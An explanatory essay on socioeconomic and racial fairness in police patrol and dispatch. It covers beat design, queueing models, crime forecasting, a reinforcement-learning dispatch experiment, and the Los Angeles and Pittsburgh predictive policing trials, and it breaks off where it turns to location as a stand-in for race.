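# Socioeconomic and racial fairness in police patrol and dispatch, and the limits of measuring it by location

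## How patrol and dispatch are planned, and what a fairness measure compares

Police patrol is the movement of officers through an area when no particular call has sent them there. Dispatch is the choice of which unit goes to which call for service, and in what order. A call for service is a request for police, usually by telephone. Decisions about patrol and dispatch largely determine how often people on a street see a police car and how long they wait for one after calling. Many forces use software to help make these decisions. It may forecast where crime will be recorded, draw the areas that units patrol, or match units to calls.

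Such plans can treat groups of people unequally without mentioning them. Liberatore, Camacho-Collados and Quijano-Sánchez (2021) point out in *Equity in the Police Districting Problem* that high-crime locations tend to have large minority and disadvantaged populations. Sending officers where crime is high therefore also sends them disproportionately to those populations. Most research on the fairness of patrol and dispatch nevertheless compares places rather than people. Whether comparing places is good enough depends partly on how police plan their work and what they record.

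### Beats and patrol

American police departments divide their territory into three layers, according to *Police Districting Problem* (Liberatore, Camacho-Collados and Vitoriano, 2020), a review of the mathematics of drawing patrol areas. Command districts or precincts each have a headquarters, one or more patrol cars cover each beat, and reporting districts are the smallest areas for which police keep statistics. Atlanta has six zones divided into beats, usually with one patrol unit to a beat.

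For most of the twentieth century, officers drew these boundaries with a marker on a road map, following major streets or neighbourhood edges. Mathematical models came into use in the early 1970s. A typical model groups small blocks of land into a fixed number of beats, so that every block belongs to one beat and each beat is a single connected area. Within these rules, it searches for the grouping that scores best on some objective, often an even workload.

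South Fulton, a city of about 98,000 people next to Atlanta, had seven police beats dating from the 1970s. In *Data-Driven Optimization for Police Districting in South Fulton, Georgia* (2020), Zhu, Bukharin and colleagues divided the city into 1,187 squares, each about the size of a city block. They estimated each square's workload by multiplying its number of calls by the average time police spent on a call, including travel. They then regrouped the squares to minimise the variance in workload between beats. In simulation the new design reduced that variance by more than 90 per cent, and the city council approved it in January 2020.

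An even workload is primarily a form of fairness to officers, and the 2020 review by Liberatore and colleagues presents it that way. Residents also benefit if balanced beats mean that no area's unit is constantly busy. The map with the most even workload may still be unusable. *Balancing Optimality and Diversity*, a 2024 paper on human choice among computer-generated plans, reports that Atlanta police rejected a map because its boundaries cut off access to some highways, even though it minimized workload variance across zones.

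Officers patrol when they are not answering calls. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Joint Police Patrol and Dispatch*, Repasky, Wang and Xie (2024) model patrol as movement on a network of points. At each step, a free unit stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring point in its own beat. In real forces, where an officer patrols may depend on the officer's habits, a supervisor's instructions or a list of hot spots, which are small areas with much more recorded crime than most.

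### From call to arrival

A call-taker finds out what is happening and where, and enters the call in the dispatch system with a type and a priority. The call joins a queue. Under the simple rule that Repasky and colleagues use as a baseline, the dispatcher takes the more urgent category first, takes calls within a category in order of arrival, and sends the closest free unit. The unit drives to the scene, deals with the incident and clears it. It can then return to patrol or take another call.

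Beat boundaries only partly determine which unit answers a call. If a beat's own unit is busy, the dispatcher can send one from a neighbouring beat, which leaves that beat uncovered and may force another unit to move. Some beats have no unit of their own. *Generalized Hypercube Queueing Models with Overlapping Service Regions* (2023), a study of units that share territory, includes a scenario in which nine units cover the twelve beats of one Atlanta zone. A resident's wait can therefore depend on how many people in adjoining beats are calling.

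Response time is the time from a call's arrival to an officer's arrival. It has two parts:

response time = wait for a unit + the unit's travel time

If a call waits 12 minutes in the queue and the car then takes 5 minutes to arrive, the response time is 17 minutes. Most models for drawing beats would include only the 5-minute drive. The 2020 review by Liberatore and colleagues found only one study, from 2002, that included queueing. Leaving out the queue is a serious omission when comparing service, because two areas with the same driving times can have very different waits if one has more calls than its units can handle or if its calls more often receive a low priority.

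### Forecasting where crime will be recorded

Place-based predictive policing forecasts where crime will be recorded so that police can direct patrols there. Person-based prediction instead tries to identify likely offenders or victims. The best-known place-based product in the United States was PredPol, later renamed Geolitica. The R Street Institute, a think tank, reports that standalone tools of this kind have become much less common and that forecasting is now part of broader police software suites.

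Kernel density estimation turns past crimes into a smooth map. The analyst places a small hill, called a kernel, over the location of each crime and adds up the heights of all the hills at every point. Hot spots are the peaks that form where many crimes lie close together. The analyst also chooses the width of the hills. Narrow hills can pick out single corners, while wide ones blur whole neighbourhoods together. The basic method ignores the order of events, so a burglary from eleven months ago counts as much as one from yesterday unless the analyst discards old records. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, ran the method on Baltimore data with one month of history and again with one year.

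The self-exciting point process adds time. It borrows from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Burglars often return to the same area, and some shootings provoke retaliation within a few hundred metres, so crimes can have "aftershocks" too. Johnson, McKenzie and Wong (2024), in *Predictive Policing*, set out the version behind PredPol's patent, in which the expected rate of crime in a map cell *n* at time *t* is

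$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

Here $\mu_n$ is the cell's background rate, the crime expected there regardless of recent crimes. The sum runs over past crimes in the cell, at times $t_i$. Each adds a temporary increase that fades at rate $\omega$, and $\theta$ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly triggers. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.2 and the average delay before a triggered crime, $1/\omega$, is ten days. A burglary then immediately raises the expected rate by 0.02 crimes a day, and ten days later that increase has faded to about 0.007. Nobody observes which crimes were triggered by earlier ones, so the fitting procedure alternates between estimating the probability that each one was and re-estimating the parameters from those probabilities.

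In this version, a crime affects only its own cell. In other versions, the increase spreads outwards and weakens with distance (Reinhart, *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications*, 2017).

Police turn a forecast into patrols by ranking the cells and sending officers to those at the top. In *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, Mohler, Raje and colleagues (2018) used cells 300 metres square in Indianapolis and selected 50 a day. PredPol's makers stressed that their predictions used only the type, place and time of past crimes. Both methods can run on those facts alone, and both learn from the crimes police know about, which are only some of those that occur.

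### What the records hold

Police call records mostly describe the work involved and usually omit the caller's race and income. The South Fulton data covered 69,170 calls over a year, in more than 600 categories of incident. Zhu and colleagues report that each record includes the call's time, location and category, and the time police cleared it. Systems that rank calls also record a priority. Researchers who want data on race or income tend to use the census. To help predict workload, Zhu and colleagues added eight census factors, which included population and median household income but not race. They assumed that the residents of each census block were spread evenly across it.

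Facts about areas, incidents and people are easy to confuse here. Median household income and the share of residents who are Black describe an area, while the time, type and priority of a call describe an incident. Race and income belong to a person, and become incident-level attributes only when somebody records them for a particular call or stop. One incident may also involve a caller, a victim and a suspect of different races. If 60 per cent of an area's residents are Black, that does not establish the race of a person who telephoned from the area, who may not live there.

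### Three criteria of fairness

Researchers mostly apply one of three criteria. Independence requires outcomes to be the same for every group. For example, response times should have the same distribution whichever group a call comes from. For patrol, independence usually means equal patrol time per resident. A second criterion, service in proportion to need, allows outcomes to differ if they track demand. Semsar and colleagues measure this by dividing a neighbourhood's share of police by its share of crime, so a ratio of 1 means the two shares match.

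A third criterion asks for an equal chance of detection for equal conduct. Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, require that two people who commit the same crime in different districts have roughly the same probability of arrest. If $v_i$ is the number of officers in district *i*, $c_i$ the number of offenders there and $\mathrm{disc}(v_i, c_i)$ the number whom police catch, the detection probability is

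$$f_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{disc}(v_i, c_i)}{c_i}\right]$$

An allocation is fair when $f_i$ differs between any two districts by no more than a chosen tolerance.

These criteria can lead to very different patrols. For example, a department might have 20 officers for two districts. North has 10,000 residents and 60 crimes a week, and South has 30,000 residents and 40 crimes a week. Equal patrol per resident puts 5 officers in North and 15 in South, while patrol in proportion to crime puts 12 in North and 8 in South.

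Equal detection could support either plan, depending on how police find offenders. If officers stop people at random, an offender's risk depends on the number of officers per resident, and fairness requires 5 and 15. If officers stop only offenders, and each can catch one, the risk depends on the number of officers per offender, which gives 12 and 8 as long as the crime counts are steady. When the counts fluctuate, assigning officers in proportion to average crime may no longer equalize detection. Suppose one district has exactly 10 offenders every day and another has 5 on half its days and 15 on the rest. Their averages are equal, so each would get the same number of officers, say 10. Offenders in the steady district are then certain to be caught, while the risk in the other averages about 83 per cent across days. Elzayn and colleagues therefore insist that anyone using the criterion also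 state a model of detection.

None of the criteria defines "group", which in this literature often means a set of places. In their fairness experiment, Repasky and colleagues compare a group of 20 points on a map with a group of 99 points where incidents are rarer. Elzayn and colleagues use police districts as their groups.

### Four kinds of measure

A fairness measure's findings depend on how it connects police activity to people. The simplest kind, the location-based equity measure, compares areas without using any attribute of the people or incidents in them. The University of Chicago Crime Lab (2023) built a location-based staffing model for Chicago's police to reduce the imbalance in 911 responses across neighbourhoods. Liberatore and colleagues' 2021 model also compares areas, using a service score that divides the patrol time an area receives by the time it needs given its crime risk.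 The model is designed to raise the lowest score.

A resident-weighted measure credits each area's police time or response time to its residents according to census shares. If an area receives ten hours of patrol and 30 per cent of its residents are Black, the measure credits Black residents with three hours. Liberatore and colleagues add up these credits across Madrid's Central District and compare each group's total with a goal, such as its share of the population. This requires assuming, as they state, that everyone in an area receives the same amount of patrol time. Mohler and colleagues likewise calculate patrol per member of each racial group from the number who live in the patrolled cells. Semsar and colleagues use a cruder, related method, labelling each neighbourhood by its largest racial group. In their example, a neighbourhood with 21 Black, 20 White and 10 Latino residents counts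 as Black, although only 41 per cent of its residents are Black.

Other measures weight each area by the people police contact there. In *New preprint*, the criminologist Wheeler (2018) uses the minority share of recorded police stops in each 500-metre cell of New York to estimate how many minority residents and visitors officers would stop because of extra patrols. He is concerned with disproportionate minority contact, which means that minorities make up a larger share of stops or arrests than of a reference population. The choice of weights matters a good deal in New York, where minorities are around 70 per cent of the population by his figures but around 90 per cent of the people stopped.

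The remaining kind uses data on individual incidents. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026), for example, uses New York stop records to study racial disparity in police use of force. For London, *A scalable Bayesian double machine learning framework* (2025) cites official figures from March 2024 showing that Black people were 3.3 times more likely than White people to be stopped and searched, and 6.2 times more likely to be searched for weapons. Such ratios are based on counts of searches by the recorded ethnicity of the person searched, but calculating a rate still requires dividing those counts by a population.

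The measures differ in which disparities they can detect. Policing can differ between groups because they are found in different areas (between-area disparity) or because police treat them differently in the same area (within-area disparity). A measure weighted by residents can detect only between-area disparity, because it assigns everyone in an area the same amount of policing. Weighting by past police contacts captures some within-area disparity, but assumes that new patrols will stop the same mix of people as past patrols did. Incident records can in principle show both kinds of disparity, but only for incidents that police record. New York's stop data, for example, omit encounters that never became stops.

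## The case for equal service across areas

The simplest standard for patrol and dispatch is that every area gets the same service. Much of its appeal is practical. Anyone with a map and a call log can check it. Residents who suspect that police come slowly to their side of town can ask for response times by beat, and a council, a newspaper or a court can verify the answer. Call-takers do not need to ask about race or income, so the force holds no extra personal data that could leak. If the figures show a gap, a commander can move a car or redraw a beat.

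In a sharply segregated city, equal service across areas comes close to equal service across racial groups. Police can treat two groups differently within an area only if both groups are there. If few areas contain both, almost any disparity must be between areas, so comparing areas can reveal it.

In 1970, two areas of Washington, D.C. were divided largely by race. *Equality of Distribution of Police Services* (Bloch, 1974) compared Anacostia, where about 90 per cent of the 215,700 residents were Black, with a police district west of Rock Creek Park, where 3.4 per cent of the 119,400 residents were. Anacostia therefore held 98 per cent of the two areas' Black residents and 16 per cent of their other residents. If police took ten minutes longer to reach people in Anacostia but treated everyone within each area alike, Black residents would wait about eight minutes longer on average than other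 residents, which is the ten-minute delay multiplied by the 82-point difference between those shares. If the slower area instead held 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other, the gap would be only two minutes.

### The municipal services cases

American courts first considered this reasoning in disputes over streets and sewers. In the leading case, *Hawkins v. Town of Shaw Mississippi* (1971), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit examined services in a town of roughly 1,500 Black and 1,000 white residents. Of the 451 homes with Black occupants, 439 stood in neighbourhoods where no white people lived. Black residents occupied nearly 98 per cent of the homes on unpaved streets. The town had put all its brighter mercury-vapour street lights in white neighbourhoods.

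The court inferred racial discrimination from these figures and held that residents did not have to prove that officials intended it. The judges used services in the white area as the standard for what the town owed its Black neighbourhoods, since the two areas had broadly similar needs. They also compared areas to test the town engineer's claim that streets in Black neighbourhoods were too narrow to pave, and found that the town had paved most of the equally narrow streets in white neighbourhoods. The Fifth Circuit ordered Shaw to draw up a plan to remove the disparities. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reported that removing them would cost several million dollars.

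Later decisions narrowed *Hawkins*, as Lucy and Mladenka explain in *Legal Issues of Urban Service Distribution*. In *Beal v. Lindsay* (1972), a case about parks in the Bronx, a federal appeals court held that New York had to put equal resources into its parks but did not have to keep repairing vandalism until their condition was equal. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that unequal effects alone do not violate the Constitution, though they can be evidence of intent. It listed *Hawkins* among the decisions that had gone too far.

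Equal resources across areas is a standard that a judge can apply. Lucy and Mladenka expected courts to keep looking mainly at resources, because judging results would require deciding what caused them. A federal court had already dismissed a claim that schools should be funded according to pupils' "educational needs", partly because it saw no workable way to judge those needs.

A police dispatcher can give two callers on the same street different priorities, whereas a sewer serves every house on a street in much the same way. This difference would hardly have mattered in Shaw, where only 12 of the Black-occupied homes were in neighbourhoods with any white residents, but it could matter a great deal in a mixed city.

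### Counting police by area

Black residents of Anacostia brought a similar suit, *Burner v. Washington*, whose claims included unequal police protection. Bloch, a researcher at the Urban Institute, examined that claim by comparing areas. Late in 1972, police handled 3.39 calls per officer in Anacostia and 4.37 in the district west of the park. Anacostia's two districts had 6.9 and 7.7 officers per hundred serious recorded crimes, and the western district had 7.2. Bloch concluded that the city distributed its police equally.

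Other denominators changed the comparison, so a standard of equal service across areas is clear only if it specifies what is to be equalized. The western district had 18 officers on duty per 10,000 residents and Anacostia had 15. But the western district also contained offices, and when Bloch counted daytime workers as well as residents, the figures fell to 10 in the west and 13 in Anacostia. Chicago has a similar problem today. According to Vital City's *Cities Aren't Putting Police Officers Where They're Needed Most*, the city's South and West Sides have more officers per resident than the North Side but far fewer per homicide. The South Chicago district has 6.4 patrol officers for each homicide, while the district that includes Lincoln Park has 94.

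Equal numbers of officers may also put unequal numbers of cars on patrol. Washington's police usually put two officers in a car where they considered patrol dangerous. Pairing officers is safer, but each pair can answer only one call at a time. In the western district, 75 of 81 officers rode alone, compared with 8 of 83 and 6 of 83 in Anacostia's two districts. If the other officers rode in pairs, the western district had about 78 cars and each Anacostia district had about 45.

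Bloch could not measure response time directly because officers' reports of it were notoriously unreliable and departments did not require officers to use scarce radio time to announce their arrival. A telephone survey suggested that Anacostia residents thought police came more slowly there than in some other parts of the city. Bloch treated the survey only as a reason to investigate further, because it recorded opinions and did not cover the western district.

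Patrol rules in Boston, Charlotte, Houston, Richmond and Rochester were broadly alike, according to Lucy and Mladenka's *Decision Rules and the Distribution of Urban Public Services*. Each department gave every district a minimum number of officers based on territory and population, then added more according to calls and recorded crime. Police officials said they tried to equalize response times among districts, but only Boston kept the data needed to check. Lucy and Mladenka argue that such rules look fair because staff apply them objectively, although each rule contains an unstated view of who should get what. Publishing service levels by area makes that view visible.

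Mladenka and Hill's 1978 study of 660 calls in Houston found no systematic bias in response times against poor or Black neighbourhoods. *The Distribution of Police Protection* (Thacher, 2010) recounts that most studies of the period reached similar conclusions about police resources within cities, and that researchers then largely abandoned the subject. However, equal treatment of neighbourhoods does not rule out unequal treatment of callers. *What Conditions Affect Police Response Time?*, a later analysis of more than 10,000 domestic violence calls in Houston, found that response time was associated with the complainant's race.

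Thacher compared whole police jurisdictions across the United States instead of neighbourhoods within one city. He found that poor and heavily nonwhite jurisdictions employed far fewer officers per crime than wealthy and white ones, and that the inequality had grown since 1970. Comparing places can therefore reveal major inequalities without data on individual callers. The finding also means that a city can serve all its neighbourhoods equally while they all get less protection than a richer suburb.

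District boundaries deserve scrutiny too. In *Police as Place-Consolidators*, Gordon studied a department that redrew its districts and moved towards local strategies. She found that police drew on ideas about the violence of Black neighbourhoods and the economic value of white ones.

### Calculating waits with queueing models

Departments that did not record response times could still estimate them with the hypercube queueing model, which Richard Larson, an operations researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed in the 1970s to show how cars in neighbouring beats affect one another. The model treats each car as either free or busy, so twelve cars have 4,096 possible combinations, or states. It calculates the share of time the system spends in each state, and from this the workload of each car and the average travel time to each area.

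Suppose two beats, North and South, have one car each. North produces 0.6 calls an hour and South produces 0.2, and each call occupies a car for an hour on average. Each car responds to calls from its own beat when it is free. If it is busy, the other car responds, and if both are busy, an outside unit does. In the long run, both cars are free 47 per cent of the time, only North's car is busy 24 per cent, only South's is busy 14 per cent, and both are busy 15 per cent.

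North's car is therefore busy 39 per cent of the time and South's 29 per cent, although North produces three times as many calls. South's car does much of its work in North. If North produced no calls, South's car would be busy only 17 per cent of the time. So a beat's calls and cars alone are not enough to judge the service it receives.

RAND, a research organization, developed the Patrol Car Allocation Model in the same decade to decide how many cars each precinct should have on each shift. For a given number of cars, it estimates how long calls of each priority will queue and how long cars will take to travel. A planner can then find the fewest cars that keep waits below a limit in every precinct, or distribute a fixed number of cars to minimize the average wait. These aims can conflict, because the lowest citywide average may leave a quiet, distant precinct with long waits. The 2020 review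 by Liberatore and colleagues includes only one study that accounted for queueing when drawing beats, and that study took its waiting times from this model.

### A system that learns patrol and dispatch together

Both models leave planners to decide where cars patrol and which car takes a call. Repasky and colleagues built a system that learns to make both decisions together in simulation. They describe it as the first to do so, although *Learning to Send Reinforcements* (2023) had already presented a system that jointly learns to dispatch officers and reschedule their patrols.

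In the simulation, waiting calls go into a queue with limited space. If a new call arrives when the queue is full, the call that has waited longest disappears. The system receives a reward at each step, which is always zero or negative:

$$R(t) = -\Big(\sum_{j\ \text{dispatched}} \rho_j\, t_{\text{response}}(j) + \sum_{j\ \text{lost}} \rho_j\,\alpha\, t_{\text{idle}}(j)\Big)$$

Here $t_{\text{response}}(j)$ is the response time for call *j*, and $t_{\text{idle}}(j)$ is how long call *j* waited before it was lost. The penalty factor $\alpha$ is 2. The weight $\rho_j$ depends only on the part of the map where the call occurred. With a weight of 1, the penalty is 9 points for a call answered after nine steps and 20 points for one lost after ten steps. Halving the weight halves both penalties.

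For patrol, the system learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for each move *a* in each situation *s*. A situation includes every car's position, how long each will stay busy, and where calls are waiting. The value estimates the immediate reward plus later rewards, which count for 10 per cent less with each further step. A neural network, the Q-network, calculates these values, and each free car takes the move with the highest one. All cars share this network, so experience with one car improves decisions for all of them. The input for each car lists that car's own position first.

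Dispatch requires another method, because the number of ways to match cars with calls grows very quickly. The system solves an integer program, an optimization problem in which each match is either made or not. In essence, it chooses the matches that minimize

$$\sum_{i,j} x_{ij}\,\bigl(t_{ij} - \delta_i - \delta_j\bigr)$$

where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if car *i* goes to call *j* and 0 otherwise, and $t_{ij}$ is the resulting response time. Two further networks estimate how the decision changes future rewards: $\delta_i$ is the effect of committing the car and $\delta_j$ the effect of taking the call out of the queue. Each car can take at most one call, and each call gets at most one car. (The formula in the paper does not multiply the $\delta$ terms by $x_{ij}$, which would make it best never to send anyone, so this version follows the accompanying explanation.)

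Suppose a response would take 5 steps, committing the car has an effect of −4, and clearing the call has an effect of +12. The total is 5 − (−4) − 12 = −3, so sending the car lowers the sum. If clearing the call had an effect of only +6, the total would be +3 and the system would hold the car back. A dispatcher who always sends the nearest free car does not make this calculation.

Training alternates between improving dispatch while the patrol policy stays fixed and improving patrol while the dispatch policy stays fixed. Repasky and colleagues tested the result on a simulation of three beats in southwest Atlanta, based on about 90,000 calls. Average response time fell to 9.39 minutes, from 11.7 under a policy that imitated two days of officers' recorded movements. Lost calls fell from 110 to 92 per simulation. The researchers did not compare groups of areas in this test.

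### What happened when the system aimed for equity

The equity experiment put two cars on an invented map of 119 points, divided into a small, busy group of 20 and a large, quiet group of 99. Repasky and colleagues give the small group ten times the incident probability of the large one. Their averages fit this only if the ratio applies to each point rather than to each group as a whole, in which case about two-thirds of all calls came from the small group.

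The table compares a simple rule with two learned policies. Under the simple rule, cars patrolled at random and the nearest free car took the next call in the queue. One learned policy gave both groups a weight of 1, and the other cut the large group's weight to 0.5. Response times are in steps, and lost calls are averages per simulation. The coverage ratio is the time cars spent in the large group's area divided by the time they spent in the small group's.

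| Policy | Response, small group | Response, large group | Gap | Lost calls, small group | Lost calls, large group | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 9.07 | 12.0 | 2.96 | 63.5 | 30.8 | 0.91 |
| Learned, equal weights | 8.11 | 11.8 | 3.66 | 49.3 | 38.8 | 0.93 |
| Learned, large group's weight 0.5 | 8.95 | 11.7 | 2.75 | 63.4 | 29.9 | 1.40 |

With equal weights, learning mainly helped the small group, so the gap between the groups grew. Reducing the large group's weight cut the gap from 3.66 to 2.75, and Repasky and colleagues call the resulting policy the fair one. About nine-tenths of that reduction came from slower service to the small group, while the large group's average improved by only about a tenth of a step. The average across all calls rose from 9.28 steps to 9.86, which erased about four-fifths of the equal-weight policy's improvement over the simple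 rule.

The result looks somewhat better for the large group when lost calls are counted. Each simulation should produce about 1,000 calls, roughly 670 from the small group and 330 from the large one, so the equal-weight policy lost about 7 per cent of the small group's calls and 12 per cent of the large group's. The reduced-weight policy lost between 9 and 10 per cent of each. Response-time averages leave out lost calls, so they do not reflect this change. However, the simple rule had already lost similar shares of both groups' calls.

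Coverage remained far from the target that Repasky and colleagues propose, under which cars divide their time according to each group's share of the map. The ratio of the large group's time to the small group's would have to be 99/20, or 4.95, but the policy with the reduced weight reached 1.40. Judged by need, that policy moved coverage in the wrong direction, because the large group produced about half as many calls as the small group, and time in proportion to calls would give a ratio of about 0.5. A ratio of 4.95 would not necessarily mean equal time per resident either, since a point on the map could stand for a tower block or a car park.

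It is also unclear why the weight had this effect, and Repasky and colleagues do not explain it. Halving the large group's weight makes its delays count for less, which should draw cars towards the small group. Instead, the small group waited longer and cars spent more time among the large group. The weights may be reversed in the paper, or the difference may partly reflect which versions of the policies the researchers chose to compare.

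Repasky and colleagues saved checkpoints of each policy during training and used fairness results to choose between them. They chose iteration 66 for the equal-weight policy because its response gap was smallest there and its coverage was similar to the simple rule's. For the other policy, they chose iteration 36 as a compromise between response gap, coverage and lost calls. Iteration 23 had a more even response but lost a very large number of calls. They report that the equal-weight policy had a large gap throughout training and the other did not, so the choice of checkpoint probably does not explain the whole difference. Still, the experiment is weak evidence that this weight reliably controls fairness.

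### Narrowing a gap by slowing the better-served group

Philosophers call it levelling down when equality increases only because some people become worse off. This experiment comes close to that on response time, though the large group lost fewer calls. A force with a fixed number of cars often has to slow service in one area to speed it up in another, and a department might accept that if the second area gained enough. Here the losses outweighed the gains. In each simulation, the small group's answered calls waited about 500 steps longer in total, while the large group's waited perhaps 30 fewer. The large group lost about 9 fewer calls, but the small group lost 14 more.

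The gap alone does not show this. Supporters of equal service across areas can answer that comparing areas is still sound and that the problem is how the gap is reported. A department could publish each area's response times and lost calls alongside the gap, or aim to raise service in the worst-served area, as the 2021 Madrid model by Liberatore and colleagues does. Judged by the worst-served area, the reduced weight improved response time very little.

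The groups in the experiment have no race or income, so the experiment cannot show whose service became slower. If the small group represented a busy area with a large minority population, the policy that looked fairer on the map would have made that area's residents wait longer.

Recent work still judges equity by place. *OPTIC-ER* (Tonwe, 2025) presents a dispatch system for health, fire, security and transport emergencies in Rivers State, Nigeria, with a dashboard that shows how service differs between zones. In 500 test incidents, the system always chose the facility with the shortest travel time. This is a modest achievement, because the system receives each facility's travel time and how far it exceeds the best available. Its reward depends only on that excess, so it earns the maximum reward for choosing the nearest facility to a village, even if that facility is an hour away. The dashboard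 shows this inequality but does not affect dispatch. *Social Identity, Police Surveillance, and Arrest Rates* (Davidson, Johnson and Baumgartner, 2026) also compares neighbourhoods, using 911 calls and directed patrols in Durham, North Carolina.

Repasky, Wang and Xie have since published their system in *Naval Research Logistics*, and in the abstract they make the same claims about efficiency and equity as in the 2024 version. In that earlier version, they describe the fairness they demonstrated as location-based and suggest that future work attach socioeconomic and racial information to incidents.

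## The case for following crime forecasts that leave race out

If every area gets the same amount of patrol, areas with more crime get less patrol per crime. Suppose two neighbourhoods each get 20 hours of patrol a week, and the first has 30 robberies a week while the second has 10. The first gets 40 minutes of patrol per robbery and the second gets two hours. If most people in the first neighbourhood are Black, equal patrol gives Black residents about a third as much protection for the risk they face. Supporters of forecast-led patrol conclude that officers should go where people are most likely to become victims. In their view, withholding patrols from a high-crime minority area to equalise patrol across areas would discriminate against its residents.

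A forecast that uses only the type, place and time of past crimes treats two areas with the same crime history alike, whatever the race or income of their residents. Human planners may treat them differently. The police Gordon studied drew on ideas about violence in Black neighbourhoods when they reorganized their districts.

PredPol decided against a version of its algorithm that spread patrols more evenly across racial groups. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, gave the reason that the change would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates", according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, ask whether police would be negligent to ignore accurate forecasts for fear of bias.

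The argument holds only if patrols reduce crime and records show roughly where victims are. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 National Academy of Sciences review, which found strong evidence that policing hot spots reduces crime in the short term without simply pushing it into the surrounding streets.

### The Los Angeles trial

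Between November 2011 and January 2013, the Los Angeles Police Department tested crime forecasts in its Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest divisions. Each day, a crime analyst and a self-exciting point process model separately selected 20 boxes in a division, each 500 feet by 500 feet, to target burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Officers received one of the two maps at random and did not know how it was made. The department encouraged them to patrol the boxes whenever they had time. After dropping days when no analyst was available, the researchers had 261 days with the analyst's map and 249 with the model's.

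At an average level of patrol, crime fell by 7.4 per cent with the forecasts and 3.5 per cent with the analysts' maps. Only the first fall was statistically significant, and Brantingham and colleagues say the estimates are too imprecise to show that the forecasts did better. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of programme evaluations, nevertheless presents the 7.4 per cent fall as a significant improvement on the analysts' maps.

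Brantingham and colleagues then compared arrests by race. The table gives their counts for whole divisions and for the boxes alone. They scaled the North Hollywood forecast figures up from 70 days to 82 to match the number of analyst days.

| Where police made the arrests | Black, analyst days | Black, forecast days | Latino, analyst days | Latino, forecast days | White, analyst days | White, forecast days |
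|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill, whole division | 117 | 118 | 700 | 756 | 199 | 218 |
| North Hollywood, whole division | 241 | 228 | 927 | 880 | 446 | 423 |
| Southwest, whole division | 1,887 | 1,818 | 843 | 811 | 110 | 73 |
| Foothill, boxes | 2 | 9 | 23 | 37 | 8 | 15 |
| North Hollywood, boxes | 9 | 15 | 19 | 31 | 6 | 11 |
| Southwest, boxes | 71 | 158 | 25 | 44 | 6 | 6 |

The racial mix of arrests hardly changed across whole divisions. On both kinds of day, Black and Latino people made up 80 per cent of arrests in Foothill, 72 per cent in North Hollywood, and 96 or 97 per cent in Southwest. The researchers found no significant difference in the boxes either, but there were few arrests there. In Southwest, the Black share of box arrests rose from 70 to 76 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 17, so the trial could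 easily have missed a substantial shift.

Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on forecast days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the greater number of crimes in the places the algorithm chose. Arrests per recorded crime stayed about the same in Southwest and North Hollywood and fell in Foothill, from 14.9 to 8.5 per cent. However, they counted arrests for every kind of offence, so some may have been unrelated to the crimes used to choose the boxes. The number of Black people arrested can also rise while the racial mix of arrests stays the same. In the Southwest boxes, police arrested 87 more Black people on forecast days than on analyst days, although arrests across the division fell slightly.

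The trial compares days when officers followed forecast maps with days when they followed analysts' maps. Officers were sent to hot spots on both, so the trial cannot show how either method compares with patrol that ignores hot spots. If analysts already concentrated officers in Black and Latino areas, forecasts could do the same and the comparison would not reveal it.

The trial also cannot show whether forecasts concentrate policing over the years. Forecast and analyst maps alternated at random, so crimes that officers recorded on forecast days could influence later analyst maps, and any slow build-up of policing would affect both sides of the comparison. The design fixed the number of boxes at 20 per division, so it could not show whether a citywide forecast would move officers from North Hollywood, where 15 per cent of the people arrested were Black, to Southwest, where about two-thirds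 were.

The comparison also leaves out stops and searches. The Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public in an average year, of which only 1.6 per cent are arrests. Brantingham and colleagues think it unlikely that stops rose while arrests did not, but they had no data on stops. They also say they cannot tell from this comparison whether the department's arrests were biased to begin with. Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, co-founded PredPol.

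### The Pittsburgh trial

*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) reports a 12-month experiment in Pittsburgh that came closer to a comparison with ordinary patrol. Each week, the researchers predicted hot spots and had the police send uniformed officers to some of them. Areas took turns receiving the extra patrols and serving as the comparison, a crossover design that reduces the influence of constant differences between areas, such as housing or street layout.

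The researchers left demographic, arrest and drug data out of their model, although their list of inputs includes 911 complaints about drugs. Carnegie Mellon University, where the project was based, says the model used only 911 calls and offences with victims.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues also treated the geographic spread of patrols as part of equity. Most hot spot programmes return to chronic hot spots, which have had high crime for years. The researchers added temporary hot spots, where a model predicted a short-lived rise in crime, partly so that the same few neighbourhoods would not receive all the patrols.

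Serious violent crime was 25.3 per cent lower in hot spots with extra patrols than in comparison hot spots. The number of Black and other non-white victims fell by 39.7 per cent, the kind of benefit supporters of forecasting have in mind. Only foot patrols produced a statistically significant reduction. Temporary hot spots spread the patrols more widely, but chronic ones accounted for more of the crimes prevented, so spreading patrols further could prevent fewer crimes.

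Officers made only four arrests in more than 24,000 hot spot patrols. This is good evidence that violent crime can fall without large numbers of arrests, at least when officers patrol as they did in Pittsburgh. The researchers did not report how many people officers stopped, so it is unclear how often residents were questioned or searched. Geographic spread is also a location-based measure of equity, so patrols can reach twice as many places and still fall on the same racial group if all those places have similar residents.

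### Location as a stand-in for race and income

The main objection to race-blind forecasts is that location carries much of the information about race that they leave out. In Washington in 1970, a forecast that distinguished Anacostia from the area west of Rock Creek Park would have separated Black from white residents fairly well without any data on race.

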